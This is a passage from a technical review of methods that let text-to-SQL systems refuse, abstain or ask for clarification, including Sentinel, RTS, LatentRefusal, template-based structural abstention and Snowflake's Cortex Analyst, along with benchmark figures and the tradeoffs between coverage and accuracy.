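Lee, Chay and Choi, three of TrustSQL's designers, later criticised its all-or-nothing scoring in *SCARE* (2025). They object that a single score for "correct query or refusal" doesn't show whether a system succeeds by writing good queries or by catching bad ones. The score also treats all refusals alike, whether the user should clarify the question or give up on it.

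Their benchmark therefore tests only the checking step. It pairs each of 4,200 questions about three hospital databases with a query that one of seven systems had already written. The cases are split equally among correct queries, wrong queries, ambiguous questions and unanswerable questions. The checker has to keep the query, correct it, or label the question ambiguous or unanswerable.

With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the checker, two designs gave these results:

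| | Question first, then query | Both together |
|---|---|---|
| Correct queries kept | 80% | 98% |
| Wrong queries corrected | 43% | 50% |
| Unanswerable questions found | 93% | 71% |
| Ambiguous questions found | 36% | 32% |

Judging the question first catches more unanswerable questions but rejects many good ones. Giving the combined checker the first design's verdict and reasoning as a hint worked better: it kept 96% of the correct queries and caught 87% of the unanswerable questions.

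No version found more than 39% of the ambiguous questions. For example, the checker would approve a query for "Find patients with sufficient data", although nobody had said what "sufficient" meant. Lee and colleagues also give the checker no way to withhold the answer when the question is clear but it can't fix the query, an option that a hospital would need. After the check, about half of the wrong queries were still wrong or had become wrong refusals.

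### How Sentinel decides whether to answer

Sentinel, which Song and colleagues presented in October 2026, does have that option. It monitors an existing database agent without changing it. In each of up to eight steps, the agent writes brief reasoning, runs a query and looks at the result. It then commits to a final query or refuses. Without Sentinel, even GPT-4o, the strongest of the five agents in the study, answered a third of the unanswerable questions.

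Sentinel decides in five steps:

1. Before the agent starts, a small text classifier estimates from the question alone whether the database can answer it. If the estimate is too low, Sentinel refuses at once. It repeats this check after each of the agent's steps. The researchers set the threshold so that it wrongly stopped at most 0.5% of answerable questions in a calibration set.
2. A second classifier estimates whether the agent's answer will be correct. Its input is the transcript so far, meaning the question and all the agent's reasoning, queries and results. It learned from transcripts of past runs, cut off at different steps and labelled with how each run ended.
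3. Once the agent commits to an answer, Sentinel combines this estimate with ten measurements of the run. These include the share of queries that returned no rows, the number of references to tables or columns that don't exist, and the share of values in the final query that appear neither in the question nor in earlier results.
4. Isotonic regression turns the combined score into a calibrated confidence. The researchers fitted it on the answers in the calibration set and counted any answer to an unanswerable question as wrong.
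5. Chow's rule decides whether the user sees the answer, with thresholds of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 for penalties of 1, 4 and 9.

The first classifier, which runs before the agent starts, can save a lot of work. In one run, the question asked for all prescriptions that a patient had received "in another department", but the database does not record departments. The agent spent seven steps searching admissions, procedures and diagnoses before it refused. It also refused for the wrong reason, because it had concluded that the patient had no prescriptions at all. The classifier had already put the chance that the question was answerable below 0.1%.

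The later steps catch a different kind of error. In another case, the question was about only the patient's current stay, but the agent included every earlier admission and got a wrong value. The question was answerable and the query ran, so Sentinel's only reason for withholding the answer was that its confidence was too low.

The system can also stop a run midway if the second classifier's estimate becomes very low. At a penalty of 1, this cut GPT-4o's steps by 13% without lowering its score.

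### What Sentinel changed for GPT-4o

The researchers tested Sentinel on about 2,100 questions from EHRSQL, using MIMIC-III, an older version of the hospital database. About 3% of the questions were unanswerable. The question templates did not overlap with those in the training or calibration sets. Scores here are on the original scale, where 1 is perfect:

| GPT-4o | RS(1) | RS(4) | RS(9) |
|---|---|---|---|
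| Without Sentinel | 0.08 | −1.08 | −3.02 |
| With Sentinel | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Refusing everything | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

At a penalty of 1, Sentinel reduced coverage from 84% to 55% and raised the accuracy of the answers shown to users from 54% to 69%. Out of 100 questions, the agent alone gave about 45 right answers and 39 wrong ones, while the agent with Sentinel gave about 38 right and 17 wrong. Users lost 7 right answers but avoided 22 wrong ones, which is a net benefit even if a wrong answer does only as much harm as a right one does good. But nearly a third of the remaining answers were still wrong, which few hospitals would accept.

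At a penalty of 4, Sentinel did slightly worse than refusing everything, because only 79% of the answers it showed were correct and the break-even point is 80%. At a penalty of 9, it refused nearly everything, because its confidence exceeded 0.9 for only three test questions. Its score improved from −3.02 to 0.03, but refusing every question would have scored about the same.

Nearly all the gain at a penalty of 1 came from withholding doubtful answers at the end. The first classifier made little difference because few questions were unanswerable. If a third of the questions had been unanswerable, the classifier would have accounted for about half of GPT-4o's gain.

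### A calibrated number that the user never sees

Sentinel either shows an answer or shows nothing, so to the user it is a refusing system. Internally, it depends on the same calibrated confidence that the other design would display. The second classifier's raw scores were too overconfident to use instead. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, 44% of the answers in the calibration set had a raw score of at least 0.9, but only 71% of those were correct. At a penalty of 9, Chow's rule would have accepted all of these high-scoring answers, losing an average of 1.9 points on each.

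A threshold tuned on past questions could have replaced calibration, but a hospital would have had to retune it whenever it changed its penalty for wrong answers. With calibrated confidence numbers, the hospital only has to recalculate the threshold with Chow's rule.

After calibration, the numbers were accurate enough to show to users. The expected calibration error on the test questions was between 0.03 and 0.07, depending on the agent, compared with 0.25 for the raw scores. When the second classifier alone was checked on GPT-4o-mini's answers, 51% of answers with a confidence between 0.5 and 0.6 were correct, compared with 78% of those between 0.7 and 0.8. At a penalty of 1, Sentinel would show both groups the same way, so users couldn't tell which answers were more likely to be correct.

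Users lose the most from a hidden confidence number when the penalty is high. At a penalty of 9, users of the GPT-4o agent would get almost no answers, even though Sentinel gave more than half of the questions a confidence of at least 0.5. A researcher who planned to check the SQL anyway could use many of those answers as a first draft, but refusal is safer for a doctor at a bedside, who could not use them that way.

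### How far the results carry over

The tests used one database, and its unanswerable questions were unusually easy to spot. In the training data, they came from about 16 short templates, while the answerable ones were full questions. A simple model using only the words in the question predicted answerability with an AUROC of 0.955. The first classifier may have learned the style of the templates more than what the database can answer. Song and colleagues expect detection to be harder in real use, and questions that nearly match a column are likely to be the hardest.

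The accuracy figures also depend on an LLM judge. Exact matching would reject "90" when the reference answer is "90.0", so GPT-4o-mini decided whether each mismatched answer was equivalent to the reference. In the training data, it changed the grade of a quarter of all answers from wrong to right. Under exact matching, 52% rather than 69% of the GPT-4o answers that Sentinel showed at a penalty of 1 were correct, and the gain over refusing everything fell from 0.21 to 0.03.

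The true figure is probably closer to the judge's. Two of the researchers rated 100 of the answers it had judged, without seeing its decisions. On the 93 cases where the two researchers agreed, they accepted 40 answers and the judge accepted 38. But the judge disagreed with them on 24 of those cases, so many of the labels used to train and score Sentinel must be wrong.

All five agents are old or small, and Sentinel has to train on each agent's own transcripts, so a company would need to collect new ones whenever it changed models. How well the second classifier worked also varied:

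| Agent | Accuracy of its answers without Sentinel | AUROC for correctness | RS(1) without Sentinel | RS(1) with Sentinel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54% | 0.762 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | 0.787 | −0.02 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31% | 0.707 | −0.23 | 0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 22% | 0.920 | −0.46 | 0.10 |
| Phi-4-mini | 9% | 0.921 | −0.46 | 0.04 |

Sentinel was best at detecting the errors of the two weakest agents, whose transcripts were full of failed queries and hasty answers. GPT-4o's errors looked more like its successes. Llama was also weak, but its errors were hard to detect, apparently because its transcripts were long and meandering. Song and colleagues warn that Sentinel may become less effective as agents improve and their failures leave fewer signs in the transcripts.

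A stronger agent also needs less help. Claude Sonnet 4 was right on 94% of the answerable contest questions, and an agent that accurate can answer all of them and still score well at a penalty of 9. The remaining errors are hard to detect. Al Attrach and colleagues asked Claude for the number of current patients aged 60 or above. It counted everyone without a recorded date of death and answered 44, but only one such patient was still in hospital. The query would not have failed or returned an empty result, so a monitor like Sentinel would have had little sign of the error.

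## Stopping before the query is written: RTS and LatentRefusal

Most of the methods so far judge a finished query, but a system can also stop before the query is written. Reliable Text-to-SQL (RTS) checks a language model's internal state for signs of error while the model chooses tables and columns, and it can ask the user about a doubtful choice. LatentRefusal checks the internal state after the model has processed the question and the schema, and refuses if the question looks unanswerable.

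### Why the choice of tables matters

Schema linking is the step that picks the tables and columns a question needs. For "How many orders were placed in 2023?", it should pick the Orders table and its year column. With a small database, a developer can skip this step and give the model the whole schema. Wang, Zheng and colleagues explain in *AutoLink* that this is impractical for industrial databases because the schema may not fit into the model's input and the irrelevant parts add noise. A system therefore filters the schema first and writes the query from what is left.

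A mistake in the linking step usually spoils the query. If the step leaves out the only table with customers' names, the query can't return them. If it picks a similar but wrong column, the query will probably run and return a plausible figure. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), who introduced RTS in *Reliable Text-to-SQL with Adaptive Abstention*, found that giving the query writer only the right tables and columns, instead of the full schema, raised accuracy on BIRD from 64.5% to 72.4%.

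Correct linking doesn't guarantee a correct query, though, as Akbaş and colleagues found when they gave a small model the right tables. *DeepEye-SQL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that the larger problem is the lack of a structure that enforces correctness across the whole process, rather than a flaw in any one step.

### How RTS finds a branching point

The linking model in RTS is DeepSeek-7B, fine-tuned to list the relevant tables and then the relevant columns of each. When Chen and colleagues plotted its token probabilities on BIRD, nearly all were close to 1, whether the model had picked the right table or a wrong one, so looking for low-probability tokens would not reliably catch its errors. They attribute the high probabilities to fine-tuning, which tends to make models overconfident.

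The RTS paper concludes that token probabilities are useless for this task, which goes further than its evidence supports. They could still separate right tables from wrong ones if right tables tended to get 0.9999 and wrong ones 0.999. The paper reports no comparison between RTS and a score based on token probabilities.

RTS instead looks for branching points, where a branching point is the first token that differs between the model's list and the correct list. Suppose the correct list is `lapTimes, races` and the model writes `lapTimes, results`. Everything up to the comma matches, so the branching point is the first token that differs between `races` and `results`. During training, the researchers replace that token with the correct one and let the model continue, which may reveal another branching point. More than 90% of the faulty lists had only one or two branching points. One or two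 corrections therefore usually repair the whole list, which makes it practical to ask a person for help.

The detector works in four steps:

1. The linking model processes questions whose correct tables are known. For each token, the system records the hidden states, which are the lists of numbers that the model's layers compute, and notes whether the token was a branching point.
2. For each layer, a small neural network learns to predict from the hidden state whether a token is a branching point.
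3. RTS keeps the five networks that do this best.
4. For each new token, the five networks vote. If they can't rule out a branching point, RTS stops.

The networks' average AUROC on BIRD was 0.97 for both tables and columns. Each needed about a tenth of BIRD's training set, or roughly 940 questions. A company without such a set could take past queries from its database logs and have people or a language model write the matching questions.

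RTS needs access to the linking model's hidden states, so the linking model has to be open. Any model, including a closed one, can then write the query.

### What the guarantee covers

The vote relies on conformal prediction, a statistical method that replaces a single prediction with a set of labels and guarantees how often the set includes the true one. Here the two possible labels are "branching point" and "no branching point". For each token in a held-out sample, the system computes

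score = 1 − probability that the network gave to the true label.

It then finds the value ε that about 90% of the scores do not exceed. For a new token, it keeps every label whose probability is at least 1 − ε. If new tokens resemble the held-out ones, the kept labels include the true label at least 90% of the time.

Suppose ε is 0.6, so a label needs a probability of at least 0.4 to enter the set. If a network gives a token a 0.45 chance of being a branching point, the set contains both labels. If the chance is 0.05, the set contains only "no branching point".

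Combining five networks weakens the guarantee. Over 1,000 tokens, each network may miss the true label about 100 times, for 500 misses in total. The majority vote fails on a token only if at least half of the networks miss it, so each failure uses up at least 2.5 misses. There can be at most 500/2.5 = 200 failures, which leaves a guarantee of 80%. In general, if each network has an error rate of at most α,

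P(the combined set contains the true label) ≥ 1 − 2α.

RTS uses a variant of the vote with the same guarantee. The variant's sets are never larger than the plain vote's, which helps avoid needless stops.

An 80% guarantee from RTS is an average over all tokens, and branching points are rare, so RTS may catch fewer than 80% of them. If 3 tokens in 100 were branching points, a detector that never raised an alarm would still be right about the other 97 and would satisfy the guarantee. In the tests on BIRD, RTS caught branching points more often than the theoretical level, but the theorem does not ensure this.

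The guarantee also applies only to individual tokens. Chen and colleagues compare it with the share of whole lists that are correct, which was well above 80%, but one wrong token makes a list wrong. With five tokens and a permitted error rate of 20% on each, the chance of at least one error could reach 100%, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the whole list.

New tables or new kinds of questions can break the assumption that new tokens resemble the old ones. RTS has a version that gives more weight to similar held-out tokens, with a somewhat looser bound, but the paper does not test how it handles changes in the data. Even a perfect guarantee for linking would not ensure that the query that follows is correct. Other methods try to control the rate of wrong final answers directly.

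### Three responses to an ambiguous "race"

In one BIRD question, a user asks for the race with the shortest first lap. "Race" could mean the race's name, stored in the `races` table, or its number, stored in the `raceId` column of `lapTimes`. The two readings produce different results. Chen and colleagues consider both valid, but BIRD's reference query follows only one.

Suppose the linking model starts to write `races` and the detector raises an alarm. RTS lets the model finish the name, so that it knows which table is in doubt, and then has three options. The messages here are invented:

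| Response | What the user sees | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | "No reliable answer." | The process ends |
| Ask for confirmation | "Is the table `races` relevant to your question?" | After a yes, the model continues with `races`; after a no, RTS asks for the right table |
| Offer candidates | "Do you mean `races.name` or `lapTimes.raceId`?" | The model continues with the user's choice |

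Abstaining is the worst choice here because the database can answer the question under either reading, and the user doesn't learn which word was ambiguous. Asking about `races` is quick, but a user who has never seen the tables may not know that answering yes leads to a name and answering no leads to a number. Listing the candidates shows the user both readings, though they would be easier to understand if written as "the race's name" and "the race's number". RTS can also pass the candidates to a stronger language model, but that model has no better way to determine which one the user meant.

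A second BIRD example needs a different kind of help. The user asks about the type of education at a school, and the database has two columns that might hold it, `EdOps` and `Rtype`. The database's description doesn't make clear which is right. The user knows what the question means, so offering both columns helps only if the user also knows the database.

### Results on BIRD

Without any detector, the linking model chose exactly the right tables for 79.7% of BIRD questions and exactly the right columns for 75.3%. Chen and colleagues first tested what happens if RTS simply stops at every alarm. They then added a filter, in which a second model checks whether the doubtful table is relevant and lets the process continue unless it says no. The figures for tables, per 100 questions, follow from their rates:

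| Method | Right lists | Wrong lists | Justified stops | Needless stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Stop at every alarm | 67 | 1 | 19 | 13 |
| Second model checks first | 79 | 8 | 11 | 2 |

Stopping at every alarm removes nearly all the wrong lists, but 4 in 10 stops are unnecessary. The filter recovers about 12 right lists but lets through about 7 more wrong ones. If lists are scored the way answers are, with credit for each right one and a penalty for each wrong one, the filter is worth using only if the penalty is less than about 1.6 times the credit.

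In the main test, RTS asked a person for help at every alarm, and the researchers assumed the person always answered correctly. Exact matches rose to 96.9% for tables and 96.0% for columns. The remaining errors came from branching points that the detector missed. RTS asked for help on about a third of the questions: about 19% where the model would have made a mistake and about 14% where it would have been right without help.

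When the linking model is more accurate, a larger share of RTS's requests for help are unnecessary. On Spider's development set, the model chose the right tables for 94% of questions. RTS asked for help on about 15% of all questions, and more than half of those requests were unnecessary. A company that upgrades its linking model should therefore recalibrate the detector, or users will mostly see unnecessary requests.

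The effect on the final query was smaller than the effect on linking:

| Query writer | Published method with the same model | RTS with human help | Correct tables and columns supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 55.8% | 64.7% | 66.2% |
| CodeS-15B | 58.5% | 65.2% | 66.3% |

RTS got nearly all the benefit of perfect linking. With it, DeepSeek-7B gained about 9 percentage points over the published method, or one extra correct answer for roughly every four questions on which RTS interrupted the user. Part of that gain may come from other differences between the two systems. Even with RTS, more than a third of the final queries were wrong, so a user who had just answered two questions about tables would still need a warning that the query itself might be wrong.

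A stronger query-writing model would make fewer errors of this kind, but how much RTS would improve its results is unknown. Newer models may need less help with BIRD's relatively small schemas, but early detection is probably most useful for large data warehouses.

The labels are another source of doubt. Alrashed and colleagues audited Spider, BIRD and a third benchmark, and traced more than two-thirds of apparent generator failures to flawed labels. RTS learns to identify branching points from such labels. If a reference query uses the wrong table, its detector learns to raise an alarm when the model picks the right table, and the test counts that alarm as correct.

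The research group wants to extend refusal beyond linking. Its University of Toronto project page, *About Reliable Text to SQL*, lists abstaining at any stage, including while the model writes the SQL, as a research direction. *Reliable End-to-End Text-to-SQL Generation* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, March 2026), a seven-page paper for the EDBT database conference, covers the whole process, as its title indicates.

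### Refusing from the question and schema alone

*LatentRefusal* (Ren, Hu and colleagues, 2026) moves the decision even earlier. An unmodified language model reads the question and the schema once. Before the model writes anything, a small add-on network called a probe uses the hidden states from one of the model's middle layers to estimate the probability that the question is answerable. The system refuses if this probability is below a threshold.

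Problems are hard to detect because most of the input describes tables unrelated to the question, while the sign of one may be a single missing column. The probe is therefore a small transformer with extra gates that learn to suppress irrelevant parts of the schema and strengthen signs of a mismatch. It has 19 million parameters, less than 0.3% of the main model's size. It averages over all tokens and outputs one probability.

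The researchers tested it with two open models on four datasets. They report F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged cases that are correct) and recall (the share of relevant cases that the system flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

These are the results with Qwen-3-8B. SAPLMA is an older and simpler probe, and the last column shows an online model, DeepSeek-Chat, that was only asked whether the question was answerable:

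| Dataset | What it tests | LatentRefusal | SAPLMA | Asking DeepSeek-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD-Enterprise | Private Chinese business data in six fields | 98.8 | 97.8 | 97.2 |
| AMBROSIA | Ambiguous questions paired with clear ones | 80.9 | 81.2 | 70.3 |
| TriageSQL | Medical questions | 87.1 | 82.6 | 77.8 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Reading comprehension, without SQL | 88.6 | 76.8 | 87.4 |
| Average | | 88.8 | 84.6 | 83.2 |

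With Llama-3.1-8B, LatentRefusal averaged 88.5. Much of its lead over SAPLMA comes from SQuAD, which has no databases. With Qwen, the lead is 4.2 points across all four datasets but only 1.7 when SQuAD is left out. On the business data, simply asking a model did almost as well as training a probe.

The evidence for the probe's design is also mixed. A simple linear probe scored only 70.4 on TriageSQL, so the larger network clearly helps. But removing the gates lowered the score by only 1.7 points, and reading the last layer instead of a middle one lowered it by 0.6. With 300 test questions per dataset, differences this small could be due to chance.

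For TriageSQL, Ren and colleagues report a precision of 77.2% and a recall of 99.8%, but they don't say whether these refer to answerable or unanswerable questions. Together with the accuracy of 85%, the figures imply that about half of the questions were answerable. They also imply that the probe either refused almost every unanswerable question and about 30% of the answerable ones, or let through almost every answerable question and about 30% of the unanswerable ones. A hospital that worries about false figures would want the first result, but it can't tell from the F1 which one it would get, so it would have to choose the threshold using its own questions.

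The probe's main advantage is speed. On an Nvidia A100 processor, the decision took 54 milliseconds, including about 2 for the probe itself. A method that compares ten sampled outputs took 520 or 740 milliseconds, depending on which of the paper's figures is right. In a live financial service that used a cheaper RTX 4090 card, LatentRefusal took about 467 milliseconds, which is still short for someone waiting for a report. Training is also quick, needing about 300 labelled questions and ten minutes on one A100, but a company has to repeat it for each new field.

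In that service, the probe gave a probability of 0.996 to a long question about banks whose quarterly reports needed revision and whose profit exceeded 50 million yuan. It gave 0.000 to a request for research on the transparency of a bank's financial statements, but that request is easy to refuse. Ren and colleagues found the probe sometimes failed on near-misses, such as a question about revenue when the database has only gross profit, and on questions that required joining many tables. Near-misses were also the hardest kind in TrustSQL.

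None of the comparisons includes a classifier that uses only the question's words, although such a classifier did well on Song and colleagues' hospital data. The near-perfect scores on the business data could be partly due to how people phrase requests for opinions and forecasts.

The probe estimates only whether a correct query exists, so a score of 0.996 does not mean that the model will write one. The researchers do not report how well the estimate is calibrated. If a user asks how many customers ordered something in 2023, the probe should let the question through, but the model may then count orders instead of customers. LatentRefusal also groups ambiguous questions with unanswerable ones, so it would refuse the question about races without asking which reading the user meant.

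### What a clarifying question costs

RTS can name the table or column in doubt, which neither a bare refusal nor a confidence number does. The user's answer to a clarifying question also gives the system new information, while a confidence number only describes the existing uncertainty.

Asking the user for help takes up their attention. Someone who asks 30 questions a day like those in BIRD would be interrupted on about ten of them, four of them needlessly. This may be acceptable for an analyst preparing a board report, but a manager who wants a quick figure might prefer a confidence number beside the answer. A software agent that runs overnight has nobody to ask. For such uses, an operator could let the system abstain or let a second model answer, but this would lead to more errors.

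Clarification also relies on the user knowing the answer. Chen and colleagues tested this with ten undergraduates who had never used SQL and ten students who knew it. The participants saw BIRD questions and judged whether a given table or column was relevant. Chen and colleagues report these shares of correct answers:

| Group | Simple, tables | Challenging, tables | Simple, columns | Challenging, columns |
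|---|---|---|---|---|
| No SQL experience | 100% | 93% | 100% | 89% |
| Knows SQL | 100% | 99% | 100% | 94% |

With beginners' help, RTS chose exactly the right columns for 93.3% of questions, compared with 95.8% with help from the students who knew SQL. Beginners struggled most when tables had many columns with cryptic names, such as `T-BIL` for total bilirubin in blood. The system also showed them the schema as database code, which a product could replace with plain descriptions.

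The study is small. Users who reject a table suggested by RTS have to name the right one, which is harder than judging a suggestion, and the results don't show separately how often beginners could do this. Open-ended dialogue is also harder for the system, as GPT-5's low scores on BIRD-Interact showed, so a narrow question with a few fixed choices is probably safer than a free conversation.

Even a careful user can confirm a mistake. In the site-count example, RTS might ask whether the location column is relevant. Nearly anyone would say yes because the name fits, and the query would then return the wrong count. The user can say whether "race" means a name or a number, but a question about which column still holds current data should go to the people who maintain the database.

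## Answering only approved questions: fixed templates and verified queries

RTS and LatentRefusal both estimate how likely a problem is, and in both a language model still writes the query. A company can avoid both steps by letting a system answer only questions that already have an approved query, which Wu calls structural abstention. If no approved query fits, the system has nothing to run, so it declines without the estimate that statistical abstention depends on.

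Wu's design follows from the rule that a component capable of inventing things may influence which question the system answers, but never which value it returns. A language model may therefore help the user arrive at a question, but ordinary code must turn that question into SQL, and the database must compute the figure.

Wu acknowledges that restricting the questions is an old idea. In 2003 Popescu, Etzioni and Kautz defined a class of questions that a system could be guaranteed to answer correctly, and their system refused the rest. NaLIR, a system from 2014, let users correct its interpretation of a question before it ran the query. Wu combines the two ideas with a language model, but keeps the model out of the part that produces the figure.

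### From the manager's question to a query

The system stores approved questions as templates with blanks, such as "Which store in [city] sold the most [product] in [week]?" For each template, someone who knows the data has chosen the table, the columns the blanks refer to, and how to add up the figures.

Wu divides the work among four roles. Suppose the regional sales manager who wants to know which store sold the most of a product types "best store for Phone 12 last week". The details here are invented:

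| Role | Task | In the example | Language model allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreter | Records what the user has specified and leaves the rest blank | Product: Phone 12; measure: units sold; period: last week; city: blank | Yes |
| Elicitor | Asks for what is missing | "Which city do you mean?" | Yes |
| Grounder | Finds a template that fits, or reports that none does | The template above, with Riverton as the city | No |
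| Compiler | Turns the completed template into SQL | The query below | No |

Before the compiler starts, the system shows the manager the complete question: "Which store in Riverton sold the most Phone 12 units in week 3 of the fourth fiscal quarter?" It computes nothing until she agrees. The compiler then produces:

```sql
SELECT store_name, SUM(units_sold) AS units
FROM store_model_daily
WHERE city = 'Riverton'
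  AND model_name = 'Phone 12'
  AND fiscal_week = 'Q4-W3'
GROUP BY store_name
ORDER BY units DESC
LIMIT 1;
```

The manager can't check this query, but she can check the sentence, which also shows her that the system took "last week" to mean a week in the company's fiscal calendar. RTS asks clarifying questions about tables and columns, which a user who doesn't know SQL may not understand.

The grounder must never guess by choosing the nearest match. The compiler must always produce the same query for the same question, so an auditor can reconstruct the query behind any figure from the confirmed question alone.

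### When no template fits

If a question is incomplete, the system asks for the missing part. If it still can't find a template after several attempts, it suggests the closest questions it can answer. This is more useful than a bare "no answer" because the user learns what to ask instead.

The system also checks for requests that don't make sense as a single question. At the company Wu describes, a store could belong to more than one class, such as "premium-tier" and "standard authorized". If a user asks for phone sales across both classes, a generated query might add the two class totals and count some sales twice. If the stores sold 5,100 phones in all, 700 of them in stores that belong to both classes, the sum would be 5,800, which looks just as plausible. Wu's system instead tells the user that they have named two classes and suggests taking one at a time.

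Many managers would want the system to count each store once, and the database can do that, so Wu's claim that the request has no correct answer seems too strong. The question is ambiguous, and the best response would be to ask whether 5,100 is the total the user wants. Taking one class at a time prevents the wrong total without giving the user the one they need.

### Errors that the design does not prevent

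A user can confirm the wrong question, either because they agree carelessly, as Wu concedes may happen, or because the confirmation leaves out a detail that matters. For instance, the answer to "What did this cost centre spend last quarter?" depends on whether the accounts record a cost when the invoice arrives or when the company pays it. Wu considers a confirmation that omits this detail worse than none, because it gives the user false assurance.

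A template can also encode a wrong definition. In the query above, `units_sold` might include phones that customers later returned, and `LIMIT 1` shows only one store even if two tied. Users can't see either problem in the confirmation. Everyone who uses a wrong template gets the same wrong answer, although correcting the template once fixes it for all of them.

The site count shows both the benefit and the limit of templates. A data specialist who knew the location column was no longer used could write a template that reads the state from each site's identifier, which would return 213. But a template written to read the location column while it was still in use would keep returning 2. The company therefore has to review its templates whenever its data changes.

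Wu allows a language model to phrase the reply after the query runs, but a model that rewrites the reply freely could change the figure or mislabel it. Wu's own system was safer because it mostly inserted the result into a sentence built from the confirmed question.

The confirmation may not have appeared every time, either. In one of Wu's examples, a user types "phone sales in Riverton" and the system immediately replies with the sales for a particular date, which the user never mentioned. The reply includes the date, so an attentive user could notice it, but only after receiving the figure.

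If a software agent asks the question, no person reads the confirmation. The agent could approve it automatically, but then one language model would be checking another's work. Wu proposes a similar rule for systems that take actions, in which a model may propose an action but may not determine which one the system executes. Wu has not built a system that follows this rule.

### Two years in production

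Wu led the development of a system of this kind at Apple between 2021 and 2024. It took about a year to build and ran for roughly two. Sales staff used it to ask about sales, stock, forecasts and store visitors in two languages. They had previously depended on technical colleagues for such figures. They could not read SQL and never saw the queries.

The system had a few thousand templates, but the first few hundred provided most of the coverage because most questions followed a small number of patterns. This makes the approach more practical than it sounds, at least for a team that keeps asking similar questions.

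Wu gives no figures for accuracy, coverage or usage, so the account shows that a company can build and run such a system, but not how often the system declined a question or gave a wrong figure. The team never separately counted the questions the system answered directly, those that needed clarification and those that ended in suggestions. Wu regrets this and recommends that other teams count all three from the start.

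The team also built two systems in which a language model wrote the SQL:

| | Templates | Fine-tuned model | Agent with lookup tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it produces a query | Fills in an approved template | Writes SQL directly | Looks up dates and store names, then writes SQL |
| Range of questions | Limited to the templates | Broader | Broadest |
| Typical failure | Declines | Gives a plausible wrong answer | Gives a plausible wrong answer |
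| Same question, same query | Always | Yes, until the model changes | Not always |
| What happened to it | Ran for most of the two years | The team never deployed it | Replaced the templates |

The fine-tuned model learned from tens of thousands of question and query pairs, many of which the template system had produced in normal use. It handled common questions well enough to be usable, but the team rejected it because nothing distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones.

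The agent had the same weakness, yet it eventually replaced the templates. Wu argues that this supports the design, because the database still did the arithmetic and the agent's lookups left a partial record of how it reached a query. But the database also runs the SQL that a fine-tuned model writes, and in both cases the model can pick the wrong column or filter. The agent therefore broke Wu's central rule. Its adoption suggests that this company came to value broader coverage more than the guarantee, though outsiders can't judge whether that was the right choice without figures.

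Wu also acknowledges that the argument for templates assumes users notice a refusal but miss a wrong figure. Testing this would require giving people the same questions on both kinds of system and counting how many errors they notice, and Wu knows of no study that has done so.

### When the lost coverage is worth it

Wu recommends the design only when users can't or won't check the query, their questions keep following the same patterns, and a wrong answer does more harm than a refusal. An analyst exploring an anomaly in data she knows well meets none of these conditions. Her questions are new, she can read SQL, and being offered four other questions would only slow her down.

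The reliability score can put numbers on the third condition, as Wu suggests. Suppose all the questions are answerable. A template system answers 40% of them and gets 1% of those answers wrong. Two other systems use a language model and answer everything, one with 90% accuracy and one with 97%. These figures are invented:

| System | Coverage | Selective risk | RS(1) | RS(4) | RS(9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
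| Templates | 40% | 1% | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Model with 90% accuracy | 100% | 10% | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Model with 97% accuracy | 100% | 3% | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.70 |

The templates are better than the first model only if a wrong answer does more than about five times as much harm as a right answer does good. For them to be better than the second model, the ratio must exceed about 22. Low coverage is therefore harder to justify as models improve, and it would be harder still to justify if the model could also refuse doubtful questions.

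Whether templates are the right choice depends largely on how well models do on a company's own data. Wu defends the choice by citing an early agent's low score on Spider 2.0, but newer systems beat that score long ago. BEAVER offers better support, because even the best agents tested on it are wrong so often that answering every question would give them a negative score at a penalty of 1. A few hundred good templates could still answer a company's most common questions.

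A company can also combine the two designs, as Wu proposes, by using a template where one fits and an agent where none does. The choice between them does not depend on a confidence score. The difficulty is telling users that the two kinds of answer are not equally reliable.

### What Snowflake's product does when unsure

Snowflake and Databricks, two large data-platform companies, sell products that resemble this combination. In both, a customer's data team can store approved queries, but a language model also writes new ones.

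According to the overview in Snowflake's *Cortex Analyst*, the product of that name uses language models to write SQL with the help of a semantic view, which defines a company's metrics, business terms and table joins. Its first choice of model is Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Snowflake's *Cortex Analyst REST API*, the reference for developers who connect Cortex Analyst to their own applications, specifies that a response contains either a query or a list of suggested questions, but not both. Cortex Analyst suggests questions when the user's question is ambiguous and it could not produce SQL for it. In the reference's example, the suggestions are "which company had the most revenue?" and "which company placed the most orders?" The user can choose the intended meaning without knowing anything about the tables.

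When the response contains a query, it can also include a sentence that begins "We interpreted your question as". This resembles Wu's confirmation, but it arrives together with the SQL. A developer could show the sentence first and run the query only after the user agrees. Even then the check would be weaker than Wu's, because no fixed rule ties the sentence to the query, so a correct sentence could accompany a wrong query.

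The response also has a "confidence" field, which holds the verified query that the system used, with its question, its SQL, who verified it and when, but no confidence number. If the system used no verified query, the field is empty.

Cortex Analyst uses a verified query as a guide rather than a fixed template. Snowflake's *Cortex Analyst Verified Query Repository* explains that when a user's question is similar to a stored one, the system uses the stored query to generate a new query. One sample entry answers "What was the profit from California last month?" If a user asked about Illinois this quarter, the model would have to change the state and the dates, and it could get either wrong. Recording who verified a query and when is optional, so a user may not learn either. Snowflake warns that inaccurate entries can make the system less accurate.

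Administrators can add their own refusals. Snowflake's *Custom instructions in Cortex Analyst* shows how to block a topic with the instruction "Reject all questions asking about users", and how to make the system ask for a product type when a question lacks one. Administrators write these rules in ordinary language, which the system interprets, and since January 2026 they have been able to store them in the semantic view itself. With Wu's templates, they would block a topic by not writing a template for it.

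Suggested questions can also mislead users about what a system can answer. Wu's system took every suggestion from its templates, so it could always answer them. In Cortex Analyst, a language model writes the opening suggestions if the data team has stored no verified queries, and Snowflake's *Onboarding questions in Cortex Analyst* warns that the system may not be able to answer them.

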